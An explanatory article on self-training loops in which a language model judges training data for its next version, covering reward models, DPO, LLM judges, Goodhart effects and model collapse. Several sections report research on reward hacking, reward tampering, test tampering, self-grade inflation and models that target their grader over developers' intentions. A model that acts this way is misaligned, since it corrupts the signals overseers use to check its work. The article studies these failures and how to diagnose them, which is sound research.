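# When a Model Judges the Training Data for Its Next Version

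## How a model comes to judge its own training data

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller sets of good answers. For early chat assistants, people wrote those answers, or compared a model's answers and marked the better one. A language model can now both write candidate answers and judge them, and developers can then train it on the answers it prefers. If the resulting version does the same for its successor, the process is a self-training loop.

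When such a loop goes wrong, the failure alone does not show why. Training may have changed the judge that was steering it, or the judge may have had faults from the start. In the second case, a fixed scoring rule with the same faults would have done the same damage. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing where the judge sits in the loop and what can change it.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a model is given the prompt "A train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed?" It answers by sampling, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, so four attempts usually give four different texts. One attempt shows the division clearly and reaches 60 km/h, two more reach 60 with little working, and the last multiplies instead of dividing and reaches 375. A judge scores them 5, 4, 4 and 1.

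A selection step turns the scores into training data. It can keep the best answer as an example to copy, or pair the best answer with the worst, as *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) does. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the good one more likely. After thousands of prompts, the developer saves the new weights as the next version, which writes the candidate answers for the following round.

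In every loop of this kind, the candidates therefore change from round to round, but the judge may stay the same. Nothing later in the round corrects the judge's mistakes. If the judge had given the 375 answer a 5, selection and training would have treated it like a correct answer.

### Copying selected answers

The simplest update is supervised fine-tuning. The model sees a prompt and a chosen answer, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer given the tokens before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

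$$\log \pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

over the tokens of the answer. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^t$ is the token at position $t$, $y^{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Every token gets the same push.

A loop can use this method by sampling several answers and training only on those that match a known solution. In the formula, answers that match get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. Rejected answers have no effect on training, and a wrong answer that passes the filter counts as much as a right one.

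### A separate judge that learns from people

Writing good answers is slow, and comparing two answers is usually easier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on such comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The first round of supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst.

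The rankings trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of a next token. The number is a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training fits the scores to a standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict that a person is equally likely to prefer either answer. A lead of 1 point predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 points predicts an 88% chance. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

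The reward model was imperfect from the beginning, partly because the contractors who labelled its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

In the last stage, the reward model scored new answers to 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. A model was therefore already judging training data in 2022, but it was a frozen judge, meaning a separate model whose weights stayed fixed while the other model learned. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and fitting a new reward model to them. The judge then changes between rounds, but the new information comes from people.

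### Reinforcement learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train against such a score. The model samples answers and the judge scores them. Training then makes answers that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely, by an amount that depends on the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the average score as the simplest baseline. The four answers about the train average 3.5, so their differences from the baseline are +1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −2.5. If all four had scored the same, the differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

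Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The common objective is

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a saved copy of the model from before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits the size of each single step.

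The penalty is there because the reward model's scores are only estimates. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that without the penalty the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. It can happen even when the reward model is frozen, because training moves the other model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where nobody has tested the scores.

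### Direct preference optimization

Many self-training loops use a simpler method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the same objective, score minus drift, which has an exact solution. The best possible model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

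Solving that equation for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt meet in a comparison, the extra term cancels. The remaining expression can take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training on comparisons then acts on the language model directly. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a number that training tries to make small:

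$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\text{average over } \mathcal{D} \text{ of } \log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

$$\text{where } g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs.
- $g(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$, negative if it has fallen.
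- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference copy gives to it.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference copy holds the model back.
- $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, so it is tiny, and people work with its logarithm instead. For example, suppose the reference copy assigns a log-probability of −40 to the preferred answer and −38 to the rejected answer, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. Before the first update the two models are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$.

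After some training, the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2 to −38, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 8 to −46. The bracket now holds $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.0$. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, the loss has dropped to 0.313. Each pair's update to the weights is scaled by a factor, which for this pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

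Suppose instead that the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −45 and the rejected one's from −38 to −53. The bracket is $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0$ and the loss is again 0.313, even though the preferred answer has become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO in practice, where both probabilities often fall and the rejected one falls further. One proposed consequence is that probability moves to answers that are not in the training pairs.

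DPO removes the reward model, but a person or a program still has to choose which answer is $y_w$. The formula has no term for whether that choice was correct. If the judge swaps the labels on the worked pair, the initial loss is still 0.693, and the first update is the same size but in the opposite direction.

### Prompting a language model to judge

An ordinary chat model can supply the labels in place of people or a purpose-built reward model. The developer gives it a question, two answers and written instructions, and asks which answer is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice, called LLM-as-a-judge ("LLM" is short for large language model). The judge can compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade it with a reference solution provided. To change the criteria, the developer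 only has to rewrite the instructions, whereas a reward model would need new labels and new training.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, its errors followed patterns. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and two weaker models did so in 46% and 24%. The researchers also padded 23 answers by rephrasing a list and repeating it. The weaker models preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. These models are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges, but the tests show what kinds of fault to look for. Judging each pair in both orders and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties corrects for the first fault, but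 there is no equally simple way to remove a bias toward longer answers.

Human labels still influence these judgments. Zheng and colleagues point out that chat models have often been trained on human preferences, which may be why their judgments resemble ours. Developers also write the criteria, most visibly in Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model compares answers against written principles.

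### When the judge is the model in training

A prompted judge can still be frozen, for example if it is another company's model or a saved copy of the model in training. It becomes a moving judge when the current version of the model judges its own candidates, because the same weights then produce both the answers and the verdicts. An update that makes clear answers about trains more likely also changes, to some degree, the verdicts the model will give in the next round.

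Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to change as the model trained. They argued that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, whereas a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging, since judging is a form of instruction following. But a round of bad labels can also make the model worse at recognising errors, and the model then labels the next round with that poorer judgment.

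The judge usually changes only between rounds. Version 1 labels all the data that trains version 2, and then version 2 becomes the judge, so all the labels within a round come from the same weights. The reference model in the DPO loss may also change between rounds. If each round uses the latest version as its reference, the penalty limits drift within a round but not the total drift across rounds.

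### Why developers want such loops

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is that it is cheaper than using people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI and human feedback, estimated that labeling a pair of summaries cost 6 cents with an AI and 67 cents with a human, leaving out costs such as training the annotators. The gap has since widened. In the September 2026 revision of his textbook, Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label at less than one cent.

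AI labels are cheaper, but they have a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. This makes AI labels worse for a loop in one respect, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of pairs and a consistent preference for the wrong thing does not.

The other reason is that human feedback may limit a model's ability. Yuan and colleagues argue that training a model to exceed human performance needs feedback that also exceeds it, and that reward models fitted to human preferences may be stuck at the human level. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, which weakens this argument. Liu and colleagues give that as a reason for collecting comparisons. But a person who cannot follow a long technical argument cannot reliably say which of two such arguments is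 sound.

### Checks that training cannot alter

Some tasks can be judged by an external check instead of a person or a model. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether a final answer matches the known one, or whether a program passes its tests. The check stays the same however much the model changes. It can still be incomplete, since a wrong program may pass if the tests cover too few cases.

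Even a little outside information can help a model judge. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers to each question in both orders, for twenty trials in total. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When the prompt included a reference solution, it failed in only 3 trials.

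An external check can supply the reward, or it can stay outside the training loop and only measure the result. A check outside the loop lets researchers see how a bad judge has influenced training, but it doesn't prevent that influence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that help to improve themselves, lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

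Nine cases span the range from no judge at all to systems that rewrite their own code:

| Case | What judges | Does training change the judge? | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model collapse | Nothing | There is no judge to change | None, unless developers add fresh human data |
| Self-play fine-tuning | A fixed rule that human answers beat the model's | No | The human answers |
| Self-rewarding language models | The model in training | Yes, each round | Human examples at the start; a separate model helps choose which weights to keep |
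| Majority votes and confidence | Agreement among the model's answers, or its confidence | Only if the labels are refreshed during training | Known answers, for measurement |
| Wireheading experiments | The grade the model gives itself | Yes | A measure of the work apart from the grade |
| Training against one's own judge | The model's verdict on its own answers | Yes with shared weights, no with a frozen copy | Known answers, which expose accepted errors |
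| Inherited biases | A model that labels data for a successor | Yes, if the successor judges next | An independent measure of answer quality |
| Self-improving coding agents | Mainly test suites | No, unless the agent can edit the tests | The tests it cannot edit |
| Released models | Models with written criteria, alongside other signals | Yes, if newer versions take over the judging | Human labels and executed tests |

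## Embedded failure and ordinary degradation: what each would predict

The two explanations for a failing self-training loop predict different outcomes when the judge stays the same. A failure is embedded if it occurs when the judge changes along with the model, but would not occur in an otherwise identical run where $J_0$, the judge at the start of the loop, did all the judging. It is ordinary degradation if the run also fails with $J_0$, or with some other fixed and equally imperfect source of labels.

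Both causes can operate in one loop. If accuracy falls by 10 points with a moving judge and by 4 points with the frozen one, then 4 points are ordinary degradation and 6 are embedded failure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect such mixtures in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They attribute reward hacking to a scorer that loses information, strong optimization against that scorer, and mutual adaptation between scorer and model, and only the last of these requires a moving judge.

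### An agent inside its own environment

The embedded explanation comes from work on idealised agents. Most theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and nothing in the game can change him. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, has no clean boundary with them, and is too small to hold a full model of them. She can also reason about and change herself, and a change meant as an improvement may alter her goals.

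Wireheading is one result. Suppose programmers press a reward button whenever a system does something they like. If the system chooses whatever brings the most reward, it does better by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. Building the button into the system as a sealed box doesn't remove that incentive. Demski and Garrabrant describe a different design, in which the system uses the current box to score the expected outcome of each plan. A plan to hack the box then scores badly, because nothing in the current box makes it rate that outcome highly. The embedded explanation depends on this difference between scoring a plan with the current judge and scoring it with the judge the plan would produce.

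A language model in a self-training loop only partly resembles Emmy. It need not plan or know that it is in a loop. But when it judges its own answers, training on them can change how it grades.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a formal treatment. Reward tampering, in their usage, means inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. It excludes gaming, where the agent exploits a reward function that stays intact. Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

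$$R = \theta_{d} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{r} \times (\text{rocks in the area}).$$

The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. When the agent visits the user's square, the values become correct, with $\theta_d = 1$ and $\theta_r = -1$. Each value also has its own square, and stepping on that square flips the value between −1 and +1.

An agent that maximises reward as it arrives sets both values to +1 and collects everything. A second design scores the future with its current values and predicts that changing them would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third design also uses its current values but ignores the possibility that they will change. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the two squares, so the correction goes through and it collects diamonds. Scoring with a fixed judge removes the incentive to corrupt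 the judge, but it can also preserve a judge that was wrong from the start.

### Learners that change their own future inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found a version of this tampering in very simple learners, which suggests that it does not require a capable planner. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

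Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would tend to pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does it. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict on the next step. The learner fails the test if it makes this worse guess so that the next target is easier to predict.

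Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the learner to reduce its current error, passed almost every time. When the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, learners in large populations often failed. The inner learning rule still reduced only the present error, but the outer loop kept whichever learners were doing well, including those that had made their own targets easier. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, mostly removed the effect in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

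A round of DPO or supervised fine-tuning is like the inner loop, since the labels are already fixed and the update doesn't depend on which model will judge next. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one that gives itself the highest scores has added an outer loop. This could select for lenient judges even though no single update optimizes for leniency.

### How a frozen judge fails

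The rival explanation needs none of this. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Demski and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the measure contains noise, and choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- Causal: the measure and the goal went together without one causing the other, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
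- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the measure.

"Embedded Agency" treats both Goodhart's law and wireheading as problems of embedded agency. This section draws a narrower distinction, based only on whether training changes the judge. The first three mechanisms can all occur even if the judge never changes.

Reward hacking is also hard to rule out by design. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that leaving terms out of a reward function, or ignoring fine distinctions, usually does not produce an unhackable proxy.

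In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from optimizing against a fixed judge. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human, and its score was treated as the true, or gold, score. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model against a frozen proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

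One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, so further optimization leaves the answers worse than if nobody had optimized at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, $\beta \log d$ replaces $\beta d$, and the gold score again rises and falls.

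Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy equals the true score plus such noise, and the true score is also normally distributed with the same variance, then an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point better than average. The expected gain is half the gain in proxy score, but a higher proxy score always means a better expected answer. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise does not fit these assumptions or another of Goodhart's mechanisms is at work.

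The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the methods' results well.

More recent work ties the limit to the data behind the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

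$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. They checked this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, more optimization adds nothing and may do harm. A loop that runs more rounds with no new outside information increases $K$ and leaves $M$ where it was. The theory does assume that the starting model knows nothing about which answers are good, which a pretrained language model usually does.

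Errors can also build up without optimization pressure. Suppose each version learns from the previous one's answers, and in each round 2% of the correct answers become wrong while no wrong answers become correct. After ten rounds, about 82% of the originally correct answers are still correct ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$). The loss accumulates even though no judge has changed, so growing damage is not in itself evidence of embedded failure.

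### A toy case with different optima

A small invented example shows how much a moving judge can add. Let $p$, between 0 and 1, be the amount of padding in a model's answers, and let true quality be $1 - p^2$. The judge sees quality but also gives some credit for padding:

$$\text{score} = 1 - p^2 + wp.$$

The frozen judge has $w = 0.2$, and the best response to it is $p = w/2 = 0.1$. The moving judge shares weights with the model, so suppose that it credits padding more when the model pads more, with $w = 0.2 + 0.8p$.

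If each round optimizes fully against the current judge, padding goes from 0.1 to 0.14 to 0.156 and settles at 0.167. The judge drifts because it shares weights with the model, and the next round responds to that drift, but nothing optimizes the judge itself. An optimizer that accounts for the judge's movement would instead maximise $1 - p^2 + (0.2 + 0.8p)p$, which peaks at a padding level of $p = 0.5$.

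| Loop | Padding $p$ | Judge's credit $w$ | Final score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.010 | 0.990 |
| Moving judge, each round optimizes against the current one | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1.028 | 0.972 |
| Moving judge, optimizer accounts for its movement | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.050 | 0.750 |

The highest score comes with the lowest quality. Quality falls by 0.028 in the middle row. With the frozen judge it falls by 0.010, so that much of the loss is ordinary degradation, and the other 0.018 is embedded failure. In this example, changes in the judge only amplify an existing fault. If the judge initially gave no credit for padding, the best choice in all three rows would be no padding.

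Changes in the judge can also help. If training made the judge stricter about padding, with $w = 0.2 - 0.8p$, $p$ would settle at 0.071, slightly better than with the frozen judge. Yuan and colleagues hoped for this kind of effect when they let the judge change in their self-rewarding models.

### Incentive and intention

Padding raises the score in all three rows, and in the last two it also makes the judge more generous. The model therefore has an incentive to alter the judge, in Krueger and colleagues' sense that doing so would raise performance. Intention is a stronger claim, because it would mean that the model represents the judge or the score and chooses its answers to influence it.

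Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning methods such as PPO do not generally produce models that seek reward. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that a button produces the reward, but nothing has trained it to try to get the button pressed. Turner argues that selection for high reward doesn't change this, because it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as finishing the task. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

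Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour that policy over time. Much depends on how often, in training, the rewarded action differs from the one that completes the task. Steven Byrnes pointed out that if the two match in the early examples, a model could come to value either reward or task completion.

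Another reply, in the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, gives the example of a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps pulling the left one. A network trained by the same method that also receives its own reward history as input switches after a few failures, with no further training. This second network has learned to track the reward and choose the lever that gives it, even though the training algorithm has no model of reward.

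In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts. He now considers the outcome more likely than he did in 2022, but still thinks the evidence favours his position. When Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Some readers replied that the distinction matters little in practice if a model will do almost anything, including tampering with tests, to make a task count as solved.

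Evidence from 2026 weakens Turner's position further. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that as reinforcement learning went on, OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets its grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. The study was by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. According to Apollo Research's summary, reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training, and the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this brings higher reward. That is close to what Turner described in 2022, though a reward-seeker in this sense need not tamper with the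 reward signal.

This dispute has limited bearing on self-training loops, because Turner's argument would exclude only one of the possible mechanisms, a model that reasons about its grader. The middle row of the toy table requires only shared weights. The bottom row requires something that optimizes through the judge, which could also be a developer's selection between versions or reinforcement learning in which the model's own grade is the reward.

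### Four tests

Four tests follow from the definitions. They are not an established standard in the field.

| Test | If the failure is embedded | If it is ordinary degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the judge | The failure disappears | It remains |
| 2. Substitute an unrelated judge of equal accuracy | The failure disappears | It remains, at about the same size |
| 3. Track the judge's errors across rounds | They drift towards the model's own outputs | The judge's verdicts on the same answers do not change |
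| 4. Ask what raised the score | Largely the change in the judge | The change in the answers |

Test 1 is the most direct of the four and turns the definition into an experiment. The two runs must involve similar amounts of optimization, because a frozen run that stops before the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve will look healthy even if the same judge would have failed later. The test works best in a loop where researchers can hold the labels fixed and change nothing else, as in one later experiment with majority votes.

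Test 2 checks whether the failure depends on the judge's accuracy or on its relationship to the model in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. But none of those judges was the model in training, so we can infer little from this about a judge that shares the model's blind spots. If the failure disappears with an unrelated judge, the cause could have been either the blind spots the original judge shared with the model or changes in that judge. Repeating the test with a frozen copy of the model as the judge separates the two, because the copy shares the blind spots but does not change.

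For test 3, researchers need the judge from each round to grade the same fixed set of answers, whose correctness they already know. Grading the model's latest answers instead can make an unchanged judge look worse. Suppose a frozen judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 60% of wrong answers in a confident style. If the confident style grows from 5% to 50% of the model's wrong answers, the judge's false-positive rate rises from 12.5% to 35%. On the fixed set, the frozen judge's rate would stay flat, while a judge drifting towards the model's outputs would accept more and more of the confident wrong answers.

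Test 4 splits the rise in score by having the original judge grade the new answers:

$$\underbrace{J_1(\text{new}) - J_0(\text{old})}_{\text{total rise}} = \underbrace{J_0(\text{new}) - J_0(\text{old})}_{\text{change in answers}} + \underbrace{J_1(\text{new}) - J_0(\text{new})}_{\text{change in judge}}$$

In the toy case, a model that starts with no padding scores 1. In the middle row, the score rises by 0.028, of which 0.006 comes from the answers and 0.022 from the judge. In the bottom row, the original judge would have marked the new answers down by 0.15, but the change in the judge adds 0.20, so the score rises by 0.05. The extreme case is a model whose reward is the grade it gives itself. Africa and Ting (2026) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that, for such a model, inflating the grade beats honest work whenever honest work cannot earn full marks.

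A rise in scores that remains after $J_0$ regrades the answers does not prove that the answers improved, because over-optimization against a frozen judge produces the same rise. Distinguishing over-optimization from real improvement requires an external check.

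## Model collapse: repeated training on a model's own output without a judge

In the simplest self-training loop, each version of a model trains on data that the previous version generated, with no scoring or filtering. Models still degrade in such loops, and this degradation provides a baseline for comparison with loops that have a judge.

The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. It describes two stages. In early model collapse, the model loses information about the rare content in the tails of the data. In late model collapse, its output looks little like the original data and often has much less variety.

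### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations.

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this rate exactly generates 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next version has no example to learn from.
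- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model cannot represent the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts too much probability in the valley between them, however much data there is. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because a second bell curve can match the first one perfectly.
- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, such as a bias in gradient descent. It would remain even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

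Statistical error is the main type of error, and it is enough to cause collapse. Shumailov and colleagues show that even if a model otherwise copies its data perfectly, repeated training ends with the model producing a single outcome forever. Rare outcomes tend to disappear first, but any outcome can be the one that survives, with a probability equal to its original probability. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that collapse always happens when a simple statistical model of language trains only on synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated.

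### The language-model experiment

The experiment in the *Nature* paper used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta that was already small and old in 2024. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on this real text lowered the model's perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

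The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They ran each version of the experiment five times. When later training sets contained no original text, the models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse. In one example from the runs without original text, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about English church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

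Later generations wrote more text that the original model rated as very likely, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The researchers generated text with beam search, which may have contributed to the increase in very likely text. Their search followed the five most likely continuations at each step instead of sampling at random, so it favoured common phrasing even before any retraining. Repetition alone does not explain the damage, because perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

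### A worked example with a bell curve

Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation draws $n$ values from the current model and refits it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad \text{with expected value } \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

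The variance estimate is slightly low on average because $\bar{x}$ is computed from the same values and is closer to them than the true mean is. After $k$ generations, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^k$ times the original. With $n = 100$, about 37% remains after 100 generations ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$).

The tails shrink much faster than the variance. When the variance falls to 37% of its original value, the standard deviation falls to 61%. If the centre has not moved, a value that was three standard deviations away is now almost five away, and the share of values at least that extreme drops from about 1 in 370 to less than 1 in a million.

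A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs that by chance have high variance pull the average up. The median variance after 100 generations is only about 13% of the original.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes each variance estimate correct on average, but it does not prevent collapse. The theorem of Shumailov and colleagues uses this corrected estimate, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. With $n = 100$, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, even though the average over all possible runs stays at 100%. Each refit also moves the centre by a random amount, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

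Larger samples slow collapse. With a million values per generation, 100 generations would reduce the expected variance by about 0.01%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the loop as a random walk of the model's parameters and examines how quickly the sample size must grow to prevent collapse. The sample size must grow faster if the estimate is biased.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

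In the bell-curve example, each generation's data replaces everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the internet accumulates instead, and they compare the two cases. Their mathematical model is a linear regression with $d$ inputs, $T$ new data points per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds, the test error is

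$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$, so the error under accumulation stays bounded however long the loop runs.

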